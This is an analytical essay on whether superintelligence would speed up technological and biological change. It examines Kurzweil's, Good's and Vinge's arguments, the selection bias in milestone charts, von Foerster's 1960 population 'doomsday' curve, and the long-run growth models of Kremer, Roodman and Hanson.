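# Would superintelligence make technological and biological change exponentially faster? The argument, the evidence and the difficulty of judging it

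## What exactly is being claimed?

The technological singularity and the law of accelerating returns are names for a family of ideas about the pace of history. Their supporters hold that change on Earth has been speeding up since life began. Biological evolution took some three billion years to produce animals, and people then built a technological civilisation within several thousand years. Supporters expect that machines more intelligent than people would shorten the intervals again. The idea is older than the computer. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the doubling of coal extraction, and that in the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human affairs.

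Modern versions of the claim involve two kinds of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Superintelligence far surpasses the best people at virtually all of that work. Writers set these thresholds differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures AGI against a well-educated adult, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, uses the median person. The report's threshold for superintelligence is a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have had ten years to work on a single problem with the tools of 2010, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time.

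"Evolution" also has two meanings in this literature. Biological evolution is heritable change in living populations. In the broad sense, evolution is any process that produces variants, keeps some of them and builds on those. This includes culture, and also technology, since engineers copy, alter and recombine earlier designs. The argument requires the broad sense because it treats the history of genes and the history of machines as one series.

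### The argument

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed the law of accelerating returns in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and set it out point by point in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that in an evolutionary process, the methods that one stage produces become the tools of the next. DNA made biological experiments quicker, and computers help engineers design better computers. So the rate of progress rises exponentially. People also put more money into a technology as it becomes more useful, which makes the growth rate itself grow. Progress with any one method follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off, but a new method takes over and overall growth continues. Kurzweil's main example was computing, where he counted five successive methods, from the machines of the 1890 US census to the integrated circuit. Across 49 machines, he found that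 the computing speed a given sum could buy had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

The essay includes a small mathematical model of this reasoning. The model assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Together, these assumptions give exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises. The model has no term for ideas becoming harder to find, and much of the later dispute among economists is about that omission.

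I. J. Good, a British mathematician, reached a similar conclusion without appealing to history. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He had already predicted an "explosive development in science" in a contribution to *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), once people could teach a machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger one. The 1965 passage doesn't specify how fast machines would improve. Its premises are consistent with an improvement of 1% every ten years, a doubling every week, or a series of improvements that shrink towards zero.

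Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked Good's machines to evolution in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work. People can simulate a "what if" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations far faster still would open a comparable gap over people. Vinge expected progress to become "much more rapid" once superhuman intelligence drove it, and still more intelligent entities to arrive at ever shorter intervals. He called this an analogy, and one earlier jump in speed is weak evidence for the size of the next.

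*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) restates the claim, presenting the singularity as a continuation of the accelerating rise in complexity and capability that began with life. On this account, parts that already work become building blocks for something more capable, in organisms and technology alike. Erden sets aside whether the growth later levels off. Erden also judged that the machine learning of the time could not drive such a process, chiefly because neural networks overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new. That judgement soon became outdated, because AI systems have since done a good deal of original work even though their networks may still overwrite old knowledge. The 2026 results that Genewein and colleagues credit to AI systems include a proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time and a 500,000-line program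 rewritten in another language in under two weeks.

### Three claims that come apart

These authors make different claims. One is that change has accelerated, another is that the acceleration will continue, and a third is that superintelligence would raise the pace sharply above the trend, whatever the trend was. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Vinge himself described a world in which past acceleration stops. Computer hardware would level off because engineers could not automate its increasingly complex design work, and people would look back on a "golden age" that was also the end of progress. The record of progress before hardware leveled off would not have ruled this out.

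Acceleration could also continue without superintelligence. Vinge noted that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary technical progress, and more researchers with better instruments might keep speeding it up for a long time.

Good's argument would hold even if the pace of change had been constant for a thousand years. It is also conditional, so the claim that superintelligence *would* speed up change can be true even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. Fisher and Severini say the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly made a "posthuman" future conditional on current technological trends continuing and superintelligence proving feasible, and that he thought both conditions likely but neither certain.

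Less obviously, superintelligence could arrive and leave the world on its old trend. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found three elements in every careful account of the singularity: superintelligence, acceleration, and a discontinuity, or turning point beyond which nobody can foresee events. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses as a critic, accepts the first two but plays down the discontinuity. He sees no reason to think this step more important, on a cosmic scale, than the earlier emergence of other complex systems. The old trend could also continue for a more mundane reason. Genewein and colleagues describe two opposing effects, the contribution AI makes to research and the growing effort a field needs just to keep advancing at its old rate. If the two roughly cancelled out, superintelligence would only maintain the existing trend.

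Part of the claim can be true by definition. If superintelligence is defined as a system that does ten years of a research field's work in one year, then it necessarily speeds up that work. Whether it speeds up anything else depends on how much a shortage of thinking is holding the rest back.

### What "exponentially faster" could mean

In everyday speech, "exponentially faster" means "much faster". In mathematics, a quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in each unit of time. An economy that grows by 3% every year does this, and doubles about every 23 years. The amount it adds gets larger each year, but its growth rate stays at 3%, so in proportional terms it is not accelerating.

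The table shows how many years a quantity that starts at 1 takes to reach each level on the left under four laws of growth. It takes two years to reach 2 under all four.

| Level | Linear | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 8 | 14 | 6 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 30 | 8 | 4.6 | 3.75 |
| 32 | 62 | 10 | 5.2 | 3.875 |
| 1,024 | 2,046 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.996 |
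| Infinity | never | never | never | 4 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, here one half, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes two years. Under double-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially, here doubling every two years. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity, so it doubles whenever the quantity does. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and any number of them fit into four years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the same schedule to explain a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling.

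Double-exponential and hyperbolic growth are both super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. Only the hyperbolic curve goes to infinity on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Futurists use the word for a period of change too fast to foresee, whether or not any curve goes to infinity. Kurzweil uses it in the futurists' sense, since he wrote that growth rates at his Singularity would be extraordinarily large but finite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A hyperbola may describe some period better than an exponential does, but it stops fitting before the date arrives.

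Kurzweil's best-known figures show how ambiguous the phrase is. He wrote in 2001 that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so that a century of progress at the 2001 rate would take only 25 years. He appears to have counted ten years at twice that rate, ten at four times and five at eight times, which makes 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. Over a whole century, the same method gives about 20,000 years of progress, the number he quoted for the twenty-first century. (If the rate rose smoothly instead of jumping at the start of each decade, the total would be a little under 15,000.) Plain exponential growth is enough to produce these figures, although Kurzweil also believed that the growth rate itself was rising. When the amount added each year doubles every decade, the accumulated total soon doubles every decade too, which is a constant growth rate.

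Superintelligence might instead move the world from slow exponential growth to fast exponential growth. Ord thinks a similar pattern is quite plausible for AI capability. The growth rate would climb while machines take over the research from people, then settle because each round of improvement needs some minimum time. If economic growth rose in the same way from 3% to 30% a year, the doubling time would fall from 23 years to under three. Most people would still call that an enormous acceleration, even though growth would be super-exponential only during the transition and exponential before and after it.

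The same progress can correctly be described as linear or exponential, depending on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of beating a given opponent, and Ord points out that the same programs have improved exponentially on that measure.

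### The pace of what?

A claim about speed also needs a quantity. Eden lists several that writers have used, including intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic output, energy flow per unit of a system's mass, and the dates of evolutionary milestones. Most of the debate concerns five quantities: the intervals between major milestones in the history of life and technology, the size of the human population, economic output, the capability of AI systems, and genetic change in living things. These have different units and causes, and evidence about one is evidence about another only if an argument connects them. For instance, faster computers are not evidence of faster-growing harvests unless someone shows that a lack of computation was limiting harvest growth.

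Changing the quantity being measured can also protect the thesis from refutation. World population grew hyperbolically until about 1960, then more slowly. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007) suggests that the hyperbolic growth shifted from the number of people to "human potential" or "human development". That may be true, but a theorist who can pick a new quantity whenever the old one slows down will always find acceleration somewhere.

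The gap is widest between technological and genetic change. Kurzweil (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, described evolution as working through "indirection", meaning that it created humans and humans created technology. His series starts with cells, which took billions of years, followed by the major changes of the Cambrian period, which took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens*, which took hundreds of thousands. It then moves from biology to technology because, by his account, the pace had become too fast for evolution through DNA. The series could therefore continue without the genomes of living populations changing any faster.

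Genewein and colleagues find it plausible that the culture of superintelligent machines would eventually evolve much faster than human culture, because people must compress what they know into speech and writing, while programs can copy a memory exactly and pool the experience of many instances. This, too, would be evolution only in the broad sense. Plants, animals and people would not inherit these cultural changes unless someone used the results to alter genomes or to change which organisms survive and breed.

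## Do lists of milestones show that change has been accelerating since life began?

The claim that change has been accelerating since life began depends heavily on lists of milestones, and on a chart that several authors have made from them, because no other measure that writers use for the pace of change covers the whole period from the first cells to the internet. Figures for population and output, for example, cover only humans.

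Making the chart starts with choosing and dating the most important events in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. Both axes use logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the value by ten, because the dates range from billions of years ago to a handful. On the best-known list, life began four billion years ago and the next event came about two billion years later. Writing and the wheel appeared about 4,900 years ago, and the next event came about 2,500 years after that. The points fall close to a straight line, with the time between events shrinking towards the present.

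### Two lists and one curve

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis published that list in 2002. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) describes how he built it. He took 13 sets of important events, including one from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and merged events that lay close together into 28 milestones. They start with the Big Bang and include the first flowering plants, the first orangutans, agriculture, the fall of Rome and the steam engine. The last, dated to 1995, is the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Modis assumed that all 28 were about equally important. Kurzweil then charted the list in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as evidence of an approaching singularity.

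The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list without knowing of Modis's. It has 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc and the globalisation of information in 1991. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, compared the two and found that they had no source in common. Of Panov's 30 references, 27 were in Russian. Few of the events match for the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, in which Modis has ten and Panov seven.

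Korotayev converted each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years becomes 0.01 milestones a year, and looked for the curve that fitted best. With t as the calendar year, he found:

- Modis's list: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)
- Panov's list: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)

The first formula gives about one milestone a century around 1829 and one a millennium around the year 29. Both curves are hyperbolic and go to infinity, in 2029 and 2027 respectively, whereas Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential. Each accounts for 99.9% of the variation in its list.

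### A mechanism for the curve

A good fit doesn't explain why milestones should come faster. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, propose that new things arise by recombining old ones. Suppose that M elements exist. Any pair, trio or larger group of them might combine into something new, and the model gives a group of i elements the weight αⁱ, where α is below 1, so that large combinations succeed less often than small ones. Adding up all the possible groups gives

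rate = ν[(1 + α)ᴹ − 1],

where ν sets the time scale. Once M is large, each new element multiplies the rate by about 1 + α, which is 1.67 for Modis's list and 1.84 for Panov's. Shrinking each gap by a constant factor in this way produces the hyperbola.

Recombination is a reasonable account of how engineers invent things, but this model combines the milestones themselves, so it allows the origin of the Milky Way to combine with the fall of Rome. Bellina and colleagues also studied US patents, a record that wasn't compiled by choosing great events in hindsight. The number of patents has grown exponentially since about 1860, not hyperbolically.

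They also argue that the singularity comes from treating time as continuous. If the model advances in fixed steps of, say, a year, the number of milestones is finite at every date, however fast it grows. To show this, they first fit the continuous version, which puts the singularity at about 2058 (plus or minus 18 years) for Modis's list and 2016 (plus or minus 3 years) for Panov's. When they then advance the model in steps, the next two milestones for Modis's list fall in 2045 and 2065, on either side of the supposed singularity.

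This demonstration has two weaknesses. First, Bellina and colleagues count Modis's dates back from 2020, though he counted from 2000, so their internet milestone falls in 2015. Correcting this moves all their dates for his list 20 years earlier, with the singularity at about 2038 and the next milestones at 2025 and 2045. Second, their forecast jumps from one milestone to the next instead of using fixed steps of time, and each gap is about two-thirds of the one before (45 years, 30, 20, 13 and so on). Even infinitely many such gaps add up to only about 133 years, so an infinite number of milestones would still occur by about 2103 on their dating, or 2083 on Modis's. Bellina and colleagues are right that the model has no singularity when it runs in fixed steps of time, but their forecasting procedure only postpones it.

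### How a list can produce the line by itself

A more basic objection is that the line may come from how people choose events. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, explains how this would happen. Someone who wants to cover billions of years and also include recent history cannot space events evenly in time, so a natural solution is to space them evenly on a logarithmic scale of time before the present.

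A list made in 2000 might contain events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years earlier. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each gap is nine-tenths of the time from the earlier event to 2000, so the points form a perfectly straight line on the chart. The corresponding rate is 1.11/(2000 − t), which is Korotayev's formula with a different constant and end date.

If every event is k times closer to the present than the one before, then an event at distance d is followed by one at distance d/k. The gap between them is d(1 − 1/k), which is proportional to d, so the rate of events is k/(k − 1) divided by d. When each event is half as far away as the one before, k is 2 and the constant k/(k − 1) is also 2. Korotayev's constants of 2.054 and 1.886 mean little more than that each milestone is roughly half as far from the end date as the one before.

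The derivation also works backwards. A rate of this hyperbolic form implies that every factor of ten in distance contains the same number of events. "Milestones accelerate hyperbolically towards the present" and "the list has even logarithmic spacing" are the same statement, so no fit, however close, can tell us whether history or the list maker produced the pattern. Here is how many events each author placed in each factor of ten, using the middle of the range where Panov gives one:

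| Years before 2000 | Modis | Panov |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 billion, up to 10 billion | 3 | 2 |
| Over 100 million, up to 1 billion | 4 | 2 |
| Over 10 million, up to 100 million | 3 | 2 |
| Over 1 million, up to 10 million | 2 | 2 |
| Over 100,000, up to 1 million | 4 | 3 |
| Over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Over 100, up to 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Over 10, up to 100 | 2 | 1 |
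| Up to 10 | 1 | 1 |

(Modis's remaining milestone is the Big Bang.)

The derivation does not depend on what actually happened. If equally important events had occurred once a decade for 10,000 years, a list maker who kept only those from 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago would draw the same straight line, although the pace had never changed.

The end date would also depend on when the list was made. Someone with the same habit in 1600 would choose events from 1590, 1500, 600 and about 8400 BCE. The gaps would again be 90, 900 and 9,000 years, and the rate would be 1.11/(1600 − t), with a singularity in 1600. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly similarly argues that the same chart drawn in 1800 would have shown the singularity arriving in 1800.

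If events really were crowding towards 2029 along a hyperbola, a careful observer in 1600 would have found gaps proportional to the distance from 2029, and no sign of a crisis in 1600. Lists made in earlier centuries could therefore help to separate the two explanations, but there are few of them. Korotayev mentions that in 1909 Henry Adams used two versions of his method and got two dates, 1921, which was only 12 years away, and 2025. The first date fits the selection objection and the second fits a real hyperbola, so his results don't clearly favour either explanation.

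The modern lists provide better evidence in how they treat different periods. Modis groups the printing press, the European discovery of the New World and the scientific method, which together took well over a century, into one milestone, but lists three milestones for the hundred years before 2000. A person living in 1600 would probably have split the earlier group and might have listed the Reformation separately. The older entries also closely follow our own ancestry, through the first primates, the first hominids and the split from chimpanzees. A list centred on insects or grasses would have different dates.

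Choosing other events can even reverse the trend. In *Postscript Re*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) pointed out that a pessimist could list Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. He added that someone in the 1960s could have plotted the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights and the newer liberation movements, and predicted a moral singularity in about 1969.

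### What defenders say

Kurzweil has replied to one version of this criticism, made by the journalist Kevin Drum. Drum noticed that the chart in Kurzweil's book stopped about 30 years before the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil answered by email that "it isn't valid to extend a log-log plot". He explained that a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot show the future, and that the chart shows only that the pace increased in the past. He said forecasts should use an ordinary time axis and measurements of a technology, along with an analysis of whether that technology will reach a limit. He pointed to his chart of how quickly the public adopted the telephone, television and mobile phones, and to his work on the physical limits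 of computing.

That answers Drum's extrapolation, but only by giving up the milestone chart as a guide to the future. Kurzweil still wants to use the chart as proof of past acceleration, and the selection objection to that use remains unanswered. His measurements of particular technologies are sounder evidence, but they go back only about a century and can't show anything about the Cambrian.

Korotayev's defence is more interesting because he started as a sceptic, with "lots of complaints" about which milestones Modis and Panov had chosen and how they had dated them. He changed his mind because the two had used entirely different sources and arrived at nearly the same equation. World population had also followed a hyperbola of the same form for centuries, and he argues that this is not a coincidence, since larger populations produce more inventors. The population curve also ends in 2027,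 but he attributes the close match between the end dates largely to chance.

The agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks. Their separate sources rule out copying, but not a shared habit in choosing events. Both men looked back from about 2000 and had to fit some four billion years into a couple of dozen entries. Spacing those entries evenly on a logarithmic scale guarantees a hyperbola that ends near the time of writing. The closeness of 2027 and 2029 adds little, because the end date depends almost entirely on the last few entries. A shift of 30 years is negligible for an event 430 million years ago. The date also depends on the method. Panov's own calculation from his list gave 2004, and the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko, with a different series and method, got 1981.

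Korotayev doesn't believe that change will become infinitely fast, or even several orders of magnitude faster. World population stopped following its hyperbolic curve decades before the date at which that curve reaches infinity, and he thinks the pace of technological and social change has begun to slow in the same way. On his reading, the singularity date is roughly when a long acceleration turns into a deceleration. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) also describes a decelerating pattern in the evolution of the cosmos during the first few billion years after the Big Bang. Here too the choice of scale matters, because events spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale that counts forward from the Big Bang will have lengthening gaps, just as events spaced evenly on one that counts back from today will have shrinking gaps.

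The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made his own list of milestones and also gave some of the best reasons to distrust it. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* starts with modern humans leaving Africa, 512 lifetimes of 80 years before 2040. Each later step is half as far from 2040 as the one before, passing through milestones such as the bow and arrow, agriculture and writing, and ending with the personal computer and the World Wide Web half a lifetime before 2040. The list therefore fits the formula 2/(2040 − t) by construction. Schmidhuber allows an error of about 10% on each date, which is more than 250 years either way at the step for ancient Greece. Most steps also contain several events. Another of his papers, *2006* (Schmidhuber, 2007), keeps the same steps but adds the dismantling of nuclear weapons after the Cold War to the most recent one. This much freedom would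 make it easy to find a suitable event for every step.

Schmidhuber, who was born in 1963, admitted that he wanted to see the singularity and might be picking patterns that suited him. He also imagined a historian in 1525 who noted Western printing in about 1444, the voyage to America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the dates would converge on 1540. He suggested that people and societies may give the same amount of memory to each successively longer stretch of the past. We would then remember the last lifetime in as much detail as the two lifetimes before it, and important events would always seem to be coming faster.

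Even so, technology has surely changed faster in the past few centuries than it did in the Palaeolithic, when people made similar stone tools for hundreds of thousands of years. Forgetfulness cannot explain why archaeologists find no cities or steam engines from that time. The archaeological record is enough to show this acceleration without a curve, but it concerns only people. To extend the acceleration back to the first cells, one has to weigh the invention of the radio against the evolution of sex, and the lists rest on the assumption that every milestone counts the same.

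### A forecast that came due

Modis used his list to make dated forecasts, which most authors in this field have not done. He defined the complexity that a milestone adds as its importance divided by the time until the next milestone. Because he gave all milestones equal importance, this is the inverse of the gap. He then fitted two curves to the values, using the order of the milestones instead of calendar time. One was an exponential, to represent the singularity view. The other was the growth rate of a logistic, or S-shaped, curve. This growth rate is bell-shaped, so complexity peaks and then declines. The two fit about equally well, except that the exponential overestimates the most recent complexity value and so makes the latest gap too short. According to *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, the same data can be read as the first half of a logistic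 curve or as a run-up to a singularity.

| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis reports that none of the five milestones in the exponential column arrived. He writes that there were many small advances but "nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy". He concludes that complexity is at its maximum and about to fall. He supports this by analogy with cream poured into coffee, which makes its most complex swirls midway through the mixing. The analogy is loose because human society, unlike the cup, is not a closed system.

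The curve behind the exponential column is wrong, and this part of the result holds whatever we count as a milestone. The gaps in the column shrink by more than half each time, so its dates converge on about 2022. Infinitely many milestones should have happened by then, and they did not. Kurzweil never published those dates, though, and other accelerating curves have not been ruled out. Korotayev's formula for the same list, run forward from 1995, would put milestones at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2027 before it breaks down in 2029.

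Readers could disagree about whether any milestones have arrived on that schedule. A sympathetic reader could assign deep learning to 2012 and large language models to 2020. A sceptic could call both of them applications of the computer, which Modis's list already covers with the transistor. His rules leave much to judgement, because a milestone can be a cluster of developments. The one for 1900 combines modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane. He suggests that AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering could together qualify in 2033 "in the same way", but by that standard smartphones, social media and gene editing might have qualified in about 2010. Boyer's contribution to the original list also included two future milestones, in which humans first devastate other species and the environment and then disappear.

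Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, now uses a shorter list of 14 milestones that starts with the domestication of fire and ends with AI, which he treats as comparable in importance to the internet. He still finds complexity at its peak. If we date the AI milestone to 2022, when ChatGPT was released, it came 27 years after the internet. The exponential fit had predicted a gap of 14 years and the logistic fit 38. The two previous gaps on his list were 50 and 45 years, so on this count milestones are still speeding up, though by less than the exponential fit predicted. The logistic forecast will have been exactly right if the milestone turns out to be something in 2033 instead.

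## Did population and output follow a curve that runs to infinity?

Population is a better test of long-run acceleration than a list of milestones, because choosing milestones requires someone to judge which events matter. The best-known attempt is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science* that November. *Doomsday* fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and the curve goes to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed. According to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026), the world has about 8.3 billion people, and demographers in dozens of countries worry about falling births instead.

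### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his two co-authors began with the usual models of animal populations. If the average animal leaves the same number of surviving offspring however many others there are, the population grows exponentially. In practice, crowding brings competition for food, so growth slows and the population levels off, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his co-authors suspected that people are different. People can communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population N:

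growth rate = a₀N^(1/k)

The data gave a value of 0.99 for k, which makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to the population. This is hyperbolic growth. With t as the calendar year, the fitted curve is

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

and it typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7%. Each doubling takes about half the time that remains before the end date. Here is how the formula did after publication:

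| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

World population stayed slightly ahead of the formula for three decades and fell behind it only in the mid-1990s. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which appears with other follow-ups in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*.

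The cause of the failure was much older, though. The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, as Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, but the formula required it to keep rising, to 2.7% a year in 1990 and 14% in 2020. Because a total built up over centuries responds slowly to changes in its growth rate, the curve could still match the population for a generation after the process behind it had stopped.

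The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The date 2026.87 does correspond to 13 November, but its stated error was 5.5 years either way, so the data could not have identified a particular month. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, suspects that von Foerster and his two co-authors chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the rest of the curve around it.

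The forecast fails even if we allow for that margin of error. If we move the end date to the late edge of the margin, in 2032, and keep the other constants the same, the formula still gives nearly 15 billion people for 2020. The margin measured how precisely the estimates fixed the curve, not whether population would keep following it.

The question of whether von Foerster believed the assumption came up again as the date approached. The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the paper in *Science* in 2026 under the title "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that Birchenall had described the model's early success and eventual failure well but had overlooked its humour. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says that von Foerster wanted to show that no fixed model can predict a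 system that regulates itself, and that people should limit population growth before a shortage of resources did it for them. The historian Alan MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, searched von Foerster's archive and is less sure that anyone can fully recover his intentions.

The 1960 text mostly supports Rocha. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculates that this would require roughly halving the birth rate. The global birth rate has since fallen by about that much, and most of the world's parents had fewer children without any such mechanism.

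### More people, more ideas, more food

Von Foerster's argument from cooperation did not explain how a larger population would raise its own growth rate. The economist Michael Kremer offered an answer in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which combined two older ideas. The first is that technology is "nonrival", meaning that any number of people can use an invention without using it up. A better plough is as useful to each of a million farmers as to each of a thousand, so a population with more inventors advances faster. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that the food supply limits population. When technology improves, people produce more food and more of their children survive, until the average person is as poor as before.

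Together these make a loop. More people have more ideas, better technology produces more food, and more food supports more people. Suppose that technology grows at a rate proportional to the population P, and that every 1% improvement in technology eventually raises the population by some fixed percentage. The growth rate of the population is then also proportional to P, which gives

dP/dt = cP²

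where c is a constant. The solution is a hyperbola.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. If the growth rate is proportional to P raised to some power, the simple version of the loop implies a power of 1. Using data up to 1960, Kremer estimated it at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and so could not share inventions. Those that started with more people went on to have faster technological change and faster population growth. This comparison is stronger evidence than another close fit to the world total because it draws on several separate histories. But isolated societies with more people usually had more land as well, and probably more useful plants and animals, so population may not explain all of the difference.

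In Kremer's model, extra income leads to more children, and for most of history it did. This link from food to people broke when richer families began to have fewer children, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, summarises the economist Oded Galor's explanation that once technology was improving quickly, education became more valuable, and parents chose to have fewer children and educate each of them for longer.

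More people still have more ideas, and those ideas still raise output. Better education may even partly make up for there being fewer children. But the gains now mostly go into higher incomes, so they no longer enlarge the next generation of inventors as they used to.

### One smooth curve, or several?

The loop also applies to economic output, which rises with both population and technology. Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of gross world product, the total output of all economies, going back to 10,000 BCE. Its growth rate has three parts:

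growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shocks

Here y is output, s is a constant, B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy, and δ is a steady drift, such as the wearing out of equipment. Growth is exponential on average if B is zero, and speeds up as the economy gets larger if B is positive. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the first term by about 46%. The shocks represent events that could have changed the course of history, such as an epidemic that delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years.

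Starting from output in 2019, the model projects that output will reach infinity in a median year of 2047, with a chance of about one in 10⁶⁹ that it never will. That probability assumes the model is correct. Roodman does not expect infinite output, which would violate the laws of physics. He offers the model as an "outside view", a forecast from the historical record that ignores the details of the present case, to weigh against the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

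Roodman also makes a theoretical point that is harder to dismiss. Economists find accelerating growth easier to explain than steady growth. If a society reinvests its output in everything that produces output, including people, equipment and technology, its economy tends either to shrink or to accelerate. Models produce growth at a constant rate only when the modeller assumes that some input grows steadily for reasons outside the model. Roodman ran two simulations whose starting inputs differed by about a third of one per cent. One economy stayed in poverty, while the other barely changed for thousands of years and then exploded in about 1800.

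Roodman saw a smooth acceleration in growth, but the economist Robin Hanson saw a series of steps. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson 1998, revised up to 2000) divides two million years of world product into hunting, farming and industrial modes. Within each mode, output grew exponentially and multiplied by a few hundred, and each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson concluded that the record "weakly suggests" another mode within a century, with output doubling in a matter of days.

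Hanson took the industrial economy to double about every 15 years, so an economy growing a hundred times faster would double about every 55 days. If the next mode also multiplied output by a few hundred, which takes about eight doublings, it would last about 14 months, and the one after that about four days. As Roodman notes, a long enough series of exponential modes would therefore also end in a singularity. But three modes contain only two transitions, which is very little to base a ratio on. Hanson's earlier post *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) gave the next doubling time as anywhere from one month to four years.

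The data can't easily settle which reading is right. In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel objected that figures for the ancient world are too poor to tell a steady acceleration from a long period of slow growth followed by a single jump at the Industrial Revolution. The way scholars built the figures strengthens this objection considerably. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a set of background notes to the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, found only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the very long run. One relies heavily on a single 1978 population atlas for the period before 1500. The other, by the economist Brad DeLong, combines Kremer's population estimates with income figures that begin in the nineteenth century. For most of history, then, the output figures largely reflect population estimates.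 The studies also share sources. Kremer took his earliest numbers from a 1960 article, DeLong used Kremer's, and Hanson adapted DeLong's, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

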